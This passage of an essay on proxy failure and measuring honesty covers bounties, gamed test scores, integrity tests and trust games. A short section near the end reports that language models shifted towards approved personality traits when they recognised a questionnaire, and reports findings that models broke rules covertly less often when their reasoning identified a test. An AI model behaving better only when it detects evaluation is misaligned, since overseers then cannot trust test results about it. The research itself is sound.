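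In 1887 the Bombay government asked the local natural history society whether people were breeding snakes for the bounty. The society's secretary thought this "highly improbable", and as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity. He suspected the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched to see whether the snakes were venomous. In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official who wanted more bounties, argued that breeding would never pay because the snakes grew too slowly.

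The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. It wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", so it isn't neutral, and missing records can't prove that nobody ever bred a cobra. But the story requires enough breeding to noticeably increase a city's cobra population, and that would probably have left some trace.

The rumour did affect policy. In 1877 the Bombay government considered paying more for dead snakes but rejected the idea, arguing that this would "put a premium on breeding them", though it cited no case of anyone breeding snakes.

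### One mechanism from markets to biology

John and colleagues argue that the Hanoi bounty, drug addiction and the peacock's tail share a single mechanism. A *regulator*, which may be a government, a peahen or a system in the brain, rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy for some goal. This creates pressure for the proxy and the goal to diverge whenever there are ways to raise the proxy that don't raise the goal equally. The agents don't have to intend this, because whatever raises the proxy most easily gets repeated or leaves more descendants.

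Several of their examples involve no deceit. Many female fish and birds prefer redder males, whose colour comes from carotenoid pigments and may be a sign of fitness. Some male fish have evolved to make other red pigments, which may take fewer resources to produce, and the females can't always tell the difference. Newborn opossums race for their mother's teats, and one observer counted 18 arrivals for 13 teats. The race tests their fitness, but a weak infant that has put most of its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one.

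Regulators use proxies because they can't observe most goals directly or foresee every consequence of a choice, yet still have to rank their options. John and colleagues think failure is most persistent where nothing puts pressure on the regulator. A company with misleading performance indicators will lose money and may go bankrupt, but a public institution may carry on for years. Oliver Braganza, a co-author, says in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that pressure on a measure doesn't necessarily make it useless. John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between proxy and goal, even if it doesn't harm the goal.

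They also suggest that a proxy is more likely to diverge from its target in more complex systems, because there are more ways to raise the proxy alone. This seems plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested it rigorously.

Several commentators, in the 20 commentaries published with the article, questioned how John and colleagues decide what the goal is. Nonacs argued that a peahen's goal is successful offspring, and that choosing a mate by his tail achieves it because a son who inherits a splendid tail will attract mates. Pernu observed that addiction counts as a success by the standard of the brain's dopamine system, and wanted to replace talk of goals and agents with control theory from engineering. Bartlett had the opposite complaint, that the account relies too heavily on selection and neglects the ways organisms really do pursue goals.

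John and colleagues reply that failure is always relative to a chosen goal, and that one can describe any system so that nothing has failed. They add that the target state of an engineer's controller is also a goal. Their reply is reasonable, but it means the account predicts nothing about a peacock until someone specifies a goal for the peahen. This is less of a problem for a housing association, whose members can say what they want from a treasurer.

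Fernández-Dols blames the goals instead of the proxies. He thinks ideals such as justice and safety are unattainable, and that proxies mainly give people an illusion of progress towards them. John and colleagues agree that some goals should be abandoned, such as recreating France in colonial Vietnam. But they don't think this applies to goals in general, because an imperfect proxy can still help people get closer to an ideal they will never fully reach.

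Kapeller and colleagues pointed out that a proxy can also fail because it was poor from the start. The article's reply distinguishes *closed* failure, where optimising the proxy makes it worse, from *open* failure, which has some other cause. It applies this distinction to a commentary by Konrad Szocik, who argued that counting women and non-white people in positions of power is a failed proxy for ending sexism and racism. According to the reply, most of his reasons show only that the count leaves a lot out, which is open failure, and the remedy might be to use quotas more widely. If quotas provoked a backlash, that would be closed failure, and relying on them more would probably make things worse. The housing association should ask which kind of failure affects its test. If scores had little to do with honesty even among the volunteers, the problem with the test isn't coaching.

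Ullman and Bridgers described a child watching videos on a tablet who hears a parent say it is time to put the tablet down. The child puts it on the table and keeps watching. The parent's meaning was clear, and the child chose to misunderstand it. People in Hanoi presumably also understood that the French wanted fewer rats. John and colleagues aren't sure that such cases fit their framework, but the example suggests that explaining the goal more fully won't stop people who already understand it and don't share it.

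### Paying for one task out of two

A reward can backfire without anyone misunderstanding or cheating. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a study of how employers should pay people who do several things, only some of which the employer can measure. They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, when teachers should also encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

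1. A teacher on a fixed salary is willing to work 40 hours a week. Only the total tires her, so she is happy to divide the hours as the school asks, with 20 for basic skills and 20 for curiosity.
2. The school offers a bonus that rises with test scores. Every hour she moves from curiosity to basic skills now earns her something and costs her nothing.
3. She moves all 20 hours, even if the bonus is small. With a larger bonus she might work 45 hours, all of them on basic skills.
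4. If the school thinks that an education without any curiosity is worth very little, it was better off paying a fixed salary.

The tests are accurate throughout, and pupils with higher scores have better basic skills. The teacher neglects curiosity for the same reason that a treasurer judged only by the rent she collects neglects the accounts. But the school can choose how strong the incentive is, and it may do best to offer none.

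This depends on the assumption in the first step that both tasks draw on the same limited energy. If an hour spent on basic skills didn't make an hour spent on curiosity any more tiring, the bonus wouldn't reduce the effort put into curiosity. If work on one task made the other easier, the bonus would help both.

John and colleagues report that economic models of this sort repeatedly show that employers should reward a measure less strongly when people can distort it. They cite Lincoln Electric, which paid its typists by the keystroke until some of them apparently began tapping a single key through their lunch hour. They also note that economists have tended to treat companies' use of fixed wages as evidence that fixed wages are best. This is weak evidence, since companies can keep a bad practice for a long time.

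### Scores that mix merit with skill at gaming

In choosing a treasurer, the association wants to learn which applicants are honest, not to change how they spend their time. It therefore mainly needs to know how much gaming reduces the information in the scores. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik studied this in *Muddled Information* (2019). In their model, people differ in the score they would get if nothing depended on it and in how easily they can raise their score. Observers can't see either of these.

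If everyone were equally good at gaming, scores would stay just as informative. Each applicant would add, say, 10 points, and the committee could subtract 10 from every score. Gaming makes scores less informative when applicants differ in skill, because the committee can't distinguish an honest applicant who games badly from a less honest one who games well. When little depends on the score, hardly anyone games it, so these differences have little effect. As the stakes rise, everyone adds more points, but skilled gamers add the most, so differences between scores increasingly reflect gaming skill. Frankel and Kartik prove that, under certain conditions, higher stakes make scores less informative about what people would have scored without gaming.

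We can add this to the earlier model of the honesty test by writing

M = G + sA + noise,

where A is an applicant's skill at gaming and s is how much that skill counts, which rises with the stakes. Suppose that honesty, gaming skill and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 + s², and its correlation with honesty is 1/√(2 + s²). The table shows what happens when the committee shortlists the top tenth, with both averages in standard deviations above the mean.

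| s | Correlation of score with honesty | Average honesty of shortlist | Average gaming skill of shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1.59 |

When s is 3, the test selects for gaming far more than for honesty, and the association gets less than half the benefit it got from the test when nobody gamed. Even so, the shortlist is about half a standard deviation more honest than one drawn at random. This advantage shrinks as s grows but never disappears, because gaming skill is unrelated to honesty here and only adds noise. The result would be worse if the less honest applicants were also better at gaming.

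The committee does have to read the scores differently. When s is 3, it should attribute an eleventh of a score's distance from the mean to honesty, instead of half. If it kept using half, it would estimate that its shortlist was 2.9 standard deviations more honest than the average applicant, when the true figure is 0.53.

If applicants know the committee discounts scores in this way, they have less reason to game, because each extra point helps them less. Suppose an applicant keeps adding points until the effort of adding one more would equal its benefit, and each point takes more effort than the last. In a simple version of Frankel and Kartik's model, s then equals the stakes multiplied by the share of the score that the committee credits to honesty. For s to be 1, 2 or 3, the stakes have to be 3, 12 or 33, so they must rise elevenfold for s to triple from 1 to 3. If the committee did not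 discount scores, s would triple when the stakes tripled.

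## Measuring character when people can fake it

The housing association example has so far assumed that skill at gaming the test is unrelated to honesty, so gaming makes the test less useful without making it favor dishonest applicants. That assumption is doubtful for a test of honesty, because giving false answers to get a job is itself dishonest. The applicants most willing to do it may be the ones the test is supposed to keep out.

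Psychologists have four main ways of judging how honest someone is. All of them require a large inference from what the researcher sees to what she wants to know.

| Method | What the researcher observes | What she infers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report questionnaire | Which statements people say are true of them | How they usually act, including when alone |
| Integrity test for job applicants | Their stated attitudes to theft, their admissions, or their answers about their personality | How they will behave once hired |
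| Report by an acquaintance | Another person's opinion of them | How they act when the acquaintance isn't there |
| Behavioural task | What they do or claim when cheating would pay | What they would do elsewhere, for other stakes |

Each of these inferences assumes that people have lasting dispositions that show in more than one situation. Psychologists have argued about that assumption for almost a century.

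### Is honesty one trait?

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat in various situations and compared each child's behavior across them. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter that reviews this research, reports a correlation of only about 0.20 between a child's honesty in any two situations. A teacher who caught a girl copying answers on a spelling test would have learned very little about whether she would cheat at a game.

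The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later argued from psychological experiments that most people don't have the traditional virtues or vices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains that they distinguished *stability*, acting the same way in similar situations, from *consistency*, acting the same way across different situations. They accepted that people are stable, so a clerk may pad his expenses every month, but they denied that we can infer much from this about whether he lies to his friends.

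Most of Harman and Doris's evidence was about helping people, not honesty. In one experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Harman and Doris thought a compassionate person's behaviour wouldn't depend on something so slight. Many defenders of virtue reply that they never claimed virtue was common, and that Aristotle thought it was rare.

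A correlation of 0.20 between single acts is compatible with a general trait of honesty, because any one act also depends on mood, opportunity and luck. These influences partly cancel out when researchers average over many acts. If any two acts have a correlation of r, then the averages of two separate sets of k acts have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

When the correlation r between single acts is 0.20, two sets of ten acts should correlate at 0.71, and two sets of 36 at 0.90. Psychologists do often find correlations of around 0.90 when they compare people's average behaviour over several days with their average over other days.

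*Moral Character* describes a study in which college students reported on their own honesty, compassion and fairness over nine days. Their averages in one half of the study correlated with those in the other half at between 0.66 and 0.97. A student who always claimed to be honest would appear perfectly consistent even if she lied every day, so these correlations are weaker evidence of consistent character than they appear. Another team had coders classify snippets of people's speech and found correlations above 0.47. But the coders were looking for behaviours such as gratitude and condescension, so the results don't show that honesty is consistent.

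The housing association doesn't need to settle most of this dispute. It wants a treasurer who won't take money when nobody is looking, and Doris accepts that people have "local" traits that apply only in situations as narrow as that. A treasurer who cheats at cards but never steals the rent would still suit the association. The low correlation between situations is a reason not to choose a treasurer by how she behaved in a single, quite different situation.

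### Questionnaires and private dice

The Honesty-Humility scale is among the best-studied questionnaires. It is part of HEXACO, a personality test that measures six broad traits. *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* quotes the scale's creators, who define the trait partly as "cooperating with others even when one might exploit them without suffering retaliation". The scale covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. One item asks people whether they would steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught.

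It may seem naive to expect dishonest people to say yes. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, tested whether the answers predict behaviour by reanalysing 16 studies with 5,002 responses. In a typical study, a volunteer rolls a die in private and gets about €5 if she reports a particular number. The researchers can't see the die, but they know how often that number should come up. If p is the chance of winning honestly and d is the proportion of people prepared to lie, the proportion who claim the money should be

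d + (1 − d)p.

In one of the studies, 472 people had an even chance of winning 25 cents honestly, and 74.2 per cent claimed it. Solving for d gives 48 per cent. About a third of the claims must have been false, but nobody can tell which ones. In another study, 650 people had one chance in four of an honest win, and 26.3 per cent claimed the money, so d was about 2 per cent. The difference suggests that either situations matter a good deal or the two groups of people were very different.

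Across all the studies, Heck and colleagues estimated that 26 per cent of people were willing to lie. The estimate was 38.1 per cent for people one standard deviation below the average in Honesty-Humility and 14.8 per cent for those one standard deviation above it. No other trait in the HEXACO test predicted lying once they had taken Honesty-Humility into account. The relationship was no weaker in the half of the studies where at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the task, which makes it less likely that people were just trying to act in line with answers they had recently given.

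Heck and colleagues concede that a link between saying you would cheat and actually cheating isn't very surprising. But modesty and lack of greed also predicted lying, and the questionnaire items that measure those traits have little to do with dishonesty.

This is good evidence that questionnaire answers contain some information about what people do in secret. But the research volunteers could gain by lying about the die and had no comparable reason to lie on the questionnaire. The housing association's applicants would have one. Even with candid answers, the scale is much less informative about one person than about a group. In these studies, most low scorers wouldn't lie, and about one in seven high scorers would.

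A lie doesn't always show that someone would be a bad treasurer. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* reports studies in which some people high in Honesty-Humility seem to have misreported an outcome to make the payoffs equal, although the pattern did not fully replicate across samples. They resemble a treasurer who backdates a receipt for a struggling tenant. They would score worse on a task that counts false reports, but a committee that wanted a fair-minded person might not hold that against them.

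### Other people's opinions, and different standards

An applicant can't directly fake what her acquaintances think of her. *Moral Character* cites two studies that found moderate agreement between people's ratings of their own character and ratings by those who knew them well. In one study, acquaintances of the same person also tended to agree with one another. This agreement would be hard to explain if character were invisible or changed from one situation to the next.

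However, acquaintances may agree about someone's character because they have all seen the same public behaviour. A neighbour who has known an applicant for ten years may never have seen her alone with a cash box. References and reputations depend on the same kind of report and have further problems.

Questionnaires can also mislead when everyone answers sincerely. In *Measurement Matters*, Duckworth and Yeager (2015) discuss *reference bias*, which arises when people judge themselves by different standards. Suppose Ann works at an accounting firm where staff pay for every stamp they use, and Ben works in a warehouse where most people take things home. Each rates how careful they are with other people's property on a scale from 1 to 5. Ann gives herself 3 because she once forgot to pay for a stamp. Ben gives himself 5 because he takes only an occasional box of screws, less than most of his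 colleagues take.

If everyone rates themselves against their own colleagues, the scores can rank people correctly within each workplace and still be useless for comparing workplaces. In the extreme case, where people report only how far they are above or below their local average, two workplaces will have the same average score however much they differ in honesty. A stricter culture can even lower people's scores by making them notice lapses that others ignore. This would affect the association more than an employer choosing among its own staff, because applicants for treasurer come from different workplaces. Forbidding applicants to lie wouldn't help, because neither Ann nor Ben has lied.

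A task with a die avoids this particular problem. The researchers count claims, so it doesn't matter what the volunteers regard as normal.

### What integrity tests predict

Employers have given job applicants written honesty tests for decades. In *overt* integrity tests, applicants answer questions about their attitudes to dishonesty, such as how common they think theft is or how severely employers should punish it. Some of these tests also include questions about what the applicant has stolen. The purpose of *personality-based* tests is less obvious. Their questions cover traits such as dependability and sociability, and they are designed to predict misconduct in general, including theft, absenteeism and violence.

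In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) gathered 665 correlations between integrity test scores and behaviour at work, based on 576,464 data points. They published the results in a journal the following year as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. They thought the most relevant studies for an employer were those that tested applicants, followed them after they were hired, and had someone else report on their behaviour. The table shows the average validities from those studies.

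| What the test had to predict | Type of test | Estimated validity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' ratings of job performance | Both | 0.41 |
| Misconduct of all kinds | Overt | 0.39 |
| Misconduct of all kinds | Personality-based | 0.29 |
| Theft alone | Overt | 0.13 |

The tests with the most direct questions about theft therefore predicted general misconduct much better than they predicted theft. Ones and colleagues think this is because the tests measure conscientiousness, a broad tendency to be responsible and careful, more than they measure proneness to steal. If so, the housing association, which wanted an honest treasurer, might get one who is only punctual and orderly.

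The validity of 0.13 may be low partly because employers don't catch most thieves. Ones and colleagues calculated that even if the records of theft had a reliability of only 0.30, the validity would rise no higher than 0.20. If the distributions are normal, choosing the top tenth of applicants improves the average by 0.23 standard deviations at a validity of 0.13, and by 0.68 at a validity of 0.39.

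Across all types of study, the average validity was 0.58 when people reported their own misconduct and 0.32 for other measures. Among employees who took an overt test and admitted to various kinds of misconduct at about the same time, it was 0.99, which is so close to 1 that the test and the admissions were probably two versions of the same questions. *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse*, by Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones, also relies on admissions. It reports correlations of between 0.34 and 0.51 between test scores and drug and alcohol abuse among students and employees. A person who is frank on one form will tend to be frank on another, so such correlations partly measure frankness.

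### Why a second review got lower figures

Two decades later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence again in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* and found an average validity of only 0.15 for job performance. The average for misconduct was 0.32, but it varied widely with the source of the information. It was 0.42 when people reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when researchers used employers' records and 0.11 when they used other people's reports.

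The two reviews selected their studies differently. Ones and colleagues wanted all the data they could find, so they wrote to the publishers of all 43 tests they knew to be in use in the United States. Some publishers sent computer printouts that nobody had written up. Only 247 of the 665 correlations came from published studies or reviews. Van Iddekinge and colleagues kept 104 studies that both met professional standards for validating a test and measured how individuals behaved at work. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) later replied to critics in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, saying that only about 30 per cent of the studies they could obtain from the earlier review would have qualified.

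Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* that this left only part of the evidence, and that some of the scales in the new review were not integrity tests. The second objection matters more, because scales never meant to measure integrity could well pull the average down. The test publishers replied in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They took the new results as confirmation that the tests are meaningfully related to misconduct, and blamed the more cautious conclusions on the review's limited scope.

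Test publishers have an interest in the answer. In the 2012 review, the average validity for job performance was 0.27 in studies written by publishers and 0.12 in other studies. The gap could be because publishers suppress bad results, or because they know which jobs their tests suit. Ones and colleagues had checked for bias and found practically no difference between published and unpublished results, but that comparison doesn't rule out bias by test publishers, because they can also write published studies.

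Statistical corrections also affect the results, because both reviews adjusted the correlations that researchers had observed. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which lowers any correlation with their ratings, so Ones and colleagues assumed that the ratings had a reliability of 0.52 and divided the correlations by the square root of that number. They also corrected for *restriction of range*, the effect that reduced the correlation to 0.38 within the association's shortlist. If an employer has hired only high scorers, a study of its staff will understate the test's validity among applicants. In one group of studies, the two corrections together raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.31.

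Correcting for range restriction overstates a test's validity if the employer never chose people by their scores. In 2021, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined earlier reviews of hiring tests of all kinds. They found that the earlier figures had substantially overstated the validity of many methods, according to Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, a consultancy's summary of their work. For integrity tests, leaving out this correction has a moderate effect, lowering the 0.41 for supervisors' ratings to about 0.34. Most of the gap between 0.41 and 0.15 must have another source, most likely the choice of studies.

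On either review, integrity tests tell an employer something about future misconduct. The evidence that they identify thieves is much thinner.

### How much applicants fake

To find out whether people can fake a questionnaire, psychologists ask volunteers to answer it once candidly and once as if they badly wanted a job. Most people can raise their scores substantially when told to. Real applicants also tend to score higher than people with nothing at stake, but the difference is usually smaller than in these experiments. The experiments measure the ability to fake, so they are a poor guide to how much applicants actually do it. Some applicants presumably answer candidly, while others exaggerate only as far as they think they can get away with.

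The damage from faking depends on how much it changes the way applicants rank, not on how much it raises their average score. The best evidence is therefore whether scores still predict behaviour among people who had a reason to fake.

Ones and colleagues concluded that faking "does not seem to destroy" the tests' validity. In studies that followed people over time, the validity for predicting supervisors' ratings was 0.41 among applicants and 0.26 among people who already had the job. If faking had ruined the tests, we would expect lower validity among applicants. The pattern was reversed for admitted misconduct, where overt tests had a correlation with general misconduct of 0.46 among applicants and 0.99 among employees. Ones and colleagues suggest that applicants were less willing to admit what they had done, so the lower figure may reflect underreported misconduct as well as faking on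 the test.

They had also expected the tests to work less well for complex jobs, where applicants might be better at pretending. They found no sign of this, but they had only 11 results on job performance from complex jobs, covering 754 people. In the studies they cite, integrity test scores were almost unrelated to mental ability, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.07. If cleverness made people better at faking, clever people should have scored higher, at least in any of those studies where the score mattered to the people taking the test.

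Some test designers try to make faking harder with a *forced-choice* format. An applicant has to choose between two equally flattering statements, such as "I always keep my word" and "I work hard until a job is done", instead of rating how well each one describes her. Scores on these tests generally rise less when people fake, because the best answer is harder to guess.

The format has drawbacks. An applicant who chooses the statement about keeping her word may be unusually honest, or she may just be more honest than she is hardworking. In simple versions of the test, everyone has the same total to distribute over the traits, so the scores show which of her own traits are strongest but can't easily show whether she is more honest than somebody else. Better statistical models can partly solve this problem. Hiding which trait an employer wants is harder, because someone applying to look after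 other people's money will guess that she should choose the statement about honesty every time.

### When the least honest fake best

Most tests don't measure the trait that helps people cheat on them. A pupil who cheats on a geography exam may be good or bad at geography. But an honesty test is partly meant to measure the willingness to lie that helps people cheat on it, so the errors in its scores will probably favour the less honest.

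Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, had 63 people do three tasks, such as finding the differences between pictures, and compared their reported results with their real ones. People who scored higher on a social desirability scale, which measures how much people try to look good, exaggerated their results more. The study was small and its participants weren't applying for a job, but it suggests that people who present themselves too favourably in one setting also lie in another.

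We can add this to the earlier model, M = G + sA + noise, where A is skill at gaming (including willingness to do it) and s rises with the stakes. Honesty, gaming skill and noise each still have a variance of 1, but suppose that honesty and gaming skill now have a correlation of −0.5. The score's covariance with honesty is then 1 − s/2 and its variance is 2 − s + s², so its correlation with honesty is

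(1 − s/2) / √(2 − s + s²).

The table shows what happens when the committee shortlists the top tenth, with averages again in standard deviations above the mean.

| s | Correlation of score with honesty | Average honesty of shortlist | Average gaming skill of shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.24 | −0.62 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 3 | −0.18 | −0.31 | 1.55 |

When nobody games the test, it favours honest people, who would be bad at gaming it. When s is 2, the committee does about as well as it would by drawing lots. When s is 3, it does worse, because the shortlist is less honest than the average applicant, which is a case of proxy failure. When gaming skill was unrelated to honesty, the shortlist was still 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in honesty at s = 3.

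The value of s above which higher scorers tend to be less honest depends on the correlation between honesty and gaming. It is 2 if the correlation is −0.5 and 5 if the correlation is −0.2. Nobody has a good estimate of this correlation for real applicants.

The usual checks could miss the problem completely, because the test can become more reliable as it stops being valid. Suppose the applicants took the test again under the same conditions, with fresh noise. The correlation between their two scores would be 0.50 when s is 0 and 0.88 when s is 3. It would be higher when s is 3 because gaming skill is as lasting as honesty and would account for most of the differences in scores.

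Checking the scores against supervisors' ratings might not help either, because an employee who can fool a test may also be able to fool her boss. Suppose that a supervisor's rating depends on honesty and gaming skill in the same way as the test, with noise of its own, and that s is 2 for both. The correlation between test and rating would then be 0.75, which looks excellent, although neither is correlated with honesty.

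This makes the 0.41 for supervisors' ratings less reassuring than it seems. The 0.39 for recorded misconduct is better evidence that real tests haven't reached the point where using them hurts the employer, because charm affects records less than it affects a supervisor's opinion. But a skilled deceiver leaves fewer records, and for theft, where concealment matters most, the figure was only 0.13.

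A committee can keep the score from becoming misleading by giving it less weight as gaming increases, provided applicants know that it will. In the simple model used earlier, the committee credits a share of a score's distance from the mean to honesty, and s is that share multiplied by the stakes. The share is (1 − s/2) / (2 − s + s²), which falls to zero as s approaches 2, and applicants then have no reason to game harder. The stakes would have to be 4 for s to reach 1, and about 140 for it to reach 1.9. Because s never reaches 2, the score always keeps at least a little of its value.

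An association that has promised the post to the top scorer gets no such protection. Even if the committee reads the scores sceptically, the top scorer still wins, so applicants have as much reason to game the score as before. To weaken that incentive, the association would have to give the score less weight relative to its other evidence, such as how each applicant has handled money in the past.

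### Language models that recognise a test

Language models can also look better on a test than they do elsewhere. Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave several models a standard personality questionnaire and found that their answers shifted towards socially approved traits when they had enough questions to identify it as a personality test. Those models are now old, and researchers have since turned from questionnaires to behaviour. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, and OpenAI reported that newer models were less likely to break rules covertly when their written reasoning identified the situation as a test. Training that rewards approved behaviour in situations resembling tests could produce this pattern even if a model has nothing like an applicant's wish to deceive. Whatever the cause, good behaviour in a test that a model can recognise is weak evidence of how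 it will behave when it sees no sign of a test.

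## Judging trustworthiness from signals, records and ratings

Most people decide whether to trust someone by how she behaves when they meet, what she has done before and what others say about her, without setting her a test. The housing association can use the same evidence to choose its treasurer, provided its members understand what it is evidence of.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects three clichés as misconceived: that trust has greatly declined, that we should have more of it, and that we should rebuild it. In *What we don't understand about trust* (2013), she says that "nobody sensible simply wants more trust." Sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't.

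Trust is an attitude towards someone a person relies on, while trustworthiness is the disposition and ability to do what others rely on one to do, even when nobody is watching. Either can exist without the other. If a club's members elect a charming thief as treasurer, they trust her, and the more they trust her, the less often they will check the accounts. A survey showing that 90 per cent of members trust their treasurer therefore measures the members' attitude rather than the treasurer's trustworthiness.

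Trustworthiness is hard to observe because it affects what people do only when they could gain from betrayal and might not be caught. Suppose an applicant has looked after a club's cash box for three years and no money has gone missing. If a colleague counted the cash every evening, a thief would probably have the same record. The record would be better evidence of trustworthiness if the applicant had been alone with the box, but then nobody would know for certain that no money had gone missing.

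The problem is worse when the person judging lacks expertise. In *The quest for trustworthiness* (2009), O'Neill asks how patients and citizens can judge experts who know far more than they do. A member who can't read a balance sheet has the same difficulty with a treasurer, even if the treasurer shows her everything.

### Signals that impostors can't afford

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an employer could learn about a hidden quality from what applicants choose to do. His example was education, and the reasoning goes like this:

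1. An employer would pay more for able workers but can't recognise them before hiring.
2. A qualification takes less effort for able people than for others.
3. The employer offers higher pay to anyone who has it.
4. If the extra pay is worth more than the effort it takes able people, but less than the effort it would take others, only able people get the qualification.
5. The employer finds that qualified workers really are more able, and goes on paying them more.

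The qualification works as a signal even if the course teaches nothing useful, because it is harder for one type of person to get than for the other. An expensive suit costs a thief and an honest applicant the same, so it doesn't help the committee tell them apart.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta, at first with the economist Michael Bacharach, applied this reasoning to trust. Someone deciding whether to trust a person can't see trustworthiness directly, only signs of it, which impostors have a motive to copy. She should therefore look for signs that are easy for trustworthy people to show but too hard for impostors to fake. Gambetta and Heather Hamill later studied taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who have to judge quickly whether a stranger is a passenger or a robber. An honest passenger may show a good sign without any effort. For example, a father taking his small daughter home reassures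 the driver by having her with him, while a robber would have to find a child to bring along.

Suppose the post of treasurer pays £2,000, and a dishonest treasurer would expect to steal another £3,000. The committee will appoint anyone who submits five years of accounts, checked by an outside accountant, for every club whose money she has handled. This would cost an honest applicant £500 but a dishonest one £6,000, because she would have to repay what she took and forge the missing paperwork.

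| | Honest applicant | Dishonest applicant | Dishonest applicant with a cheap forger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the post | £2,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Cost of submitting accounts | £500 | £6,000 | £1,000 |
| Net gain | £1,500 | −£1,000 | £4,000 |

At first only honest applicants submit accounts, so the committee can rely on the signal completely. Then somebody starts selling convincing forgeries, and the cost of imitation falls to £1,000. Now everyone submits accounts. If 70 of 100 applicants are honest, 70 per cent of those who submit are honest too, so the accounts no longer help the committee tell who is honest. The honest applicants still have to pay their £500, because anyone who sent nothing would look suspicious.

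In this example the signal is perfect if imitation costs more than £5,000 and worthless if it costs less. Real impostors differ from one another, so a signal usually loses its value more gradually. If only half of the 30 dishonest applicants can find the forger, 85 people submit accounts, of whom 82 per cent are honest.

The signal can also fail when there is more to steal, even if forging it costs the same. If the association sells a building and a thief could now expect to take £10,000, the post is worth £12,000 to her, and she will spend £6,000 to get it. A signal that is good enough for choosing the treasurer of a chess club may therefore be useless for a larger organisation.

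### The trust game

Economists have tried to observe trustworthiness directly by giving people a chance to keep money that a stranger has entrusted to them. *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the standard design. Two players who never meet receive $10 each. The first can send any part of her $10 to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever she sends. The second player then decides how much to return. A purely selfish second player would keep everything, so a first player who expected that would send nothing.

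EconPort's page of the same name gives the results for 32 pairs. Thirty of the first players sent money, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. The first players lost an average of 50 cents each. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) cites a survey in which later studies mostly found that trusting a stranger in this game roughly breaks even.

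Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first saw a summary of how the earlier players had behaved. This time only 6 of 24 second players returned a dollar or nothing, and first players gained $1.10 on average. The improvement in what first players got back was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it may have been due to chance.

The experiment kept each player's choices secret from everyone, including the experimenters, which is as close as a laboratory can get to nobody watching. But a second player who sends money back might be honouring her partner's trust, or she might just like giving money to strangers. The difference matters in choosing a treasurer, because a generous one might give away money needed for the rent.

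The results also depend heavily on the procedure. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, compared 84 runs of the game in 29 countries and found that differences in procedure explained about 40 per cent of the variation in trust and 30 per cent of the variation in trustworthiness. In their larger published review, *Trust games* (2011), they found that the multiplier experimenters applied to the money sent significantly affected trustworthiness. So if people in one town return more money than people in another, we need to check that both towns played the same game before concluding that the first town's people are more trustworthy.

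### Asking people whether they trust others

For decades, researchers have compared trust across countries and generations by asking people whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) tested what this question measures. The researchers surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and three to four weeks later 196 of them played a version of the trust game. The first player had $15, and the experimenters doubled whatever she sent to the second player.

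Students who had answered that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than the others. The margin of error was about two dollars either way, so a modest real difference is possible. Students' past behavior was a better guide to how much they sent. An index of how often they lent money or possessions and left their doors unlocked had a correlation of 0.22 with the amount.

The attitude questions did predict how people behaved when somebody trusted them. An index of three questions correlated at 0.34 with the amount students returned. Students' own descriptions of how trustworthy they were did not predict that amount. Glaeser and colleagues concluded that the best way to find out whether someone is trustworthy is to ask whether he trusts others. They suggested that honest people expect others to be honest because people judge others by themselves.

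The housing association could use this question only until applicants heard about it. A thief can claim to trust people as easily as anyone else, so the claim can't work as a signal once a job depends on it. In the same experiment, Glaeser and colleagues gave 47 of the second players the chance to promise that they would return at least as much as their partner sent, and 46 made the promise, so it couldn't separate the trustworthy from the rest either. It did make more of them return exactly what their partner had sent, but both generous and selfish returns became less common, and the average share returned did not change.

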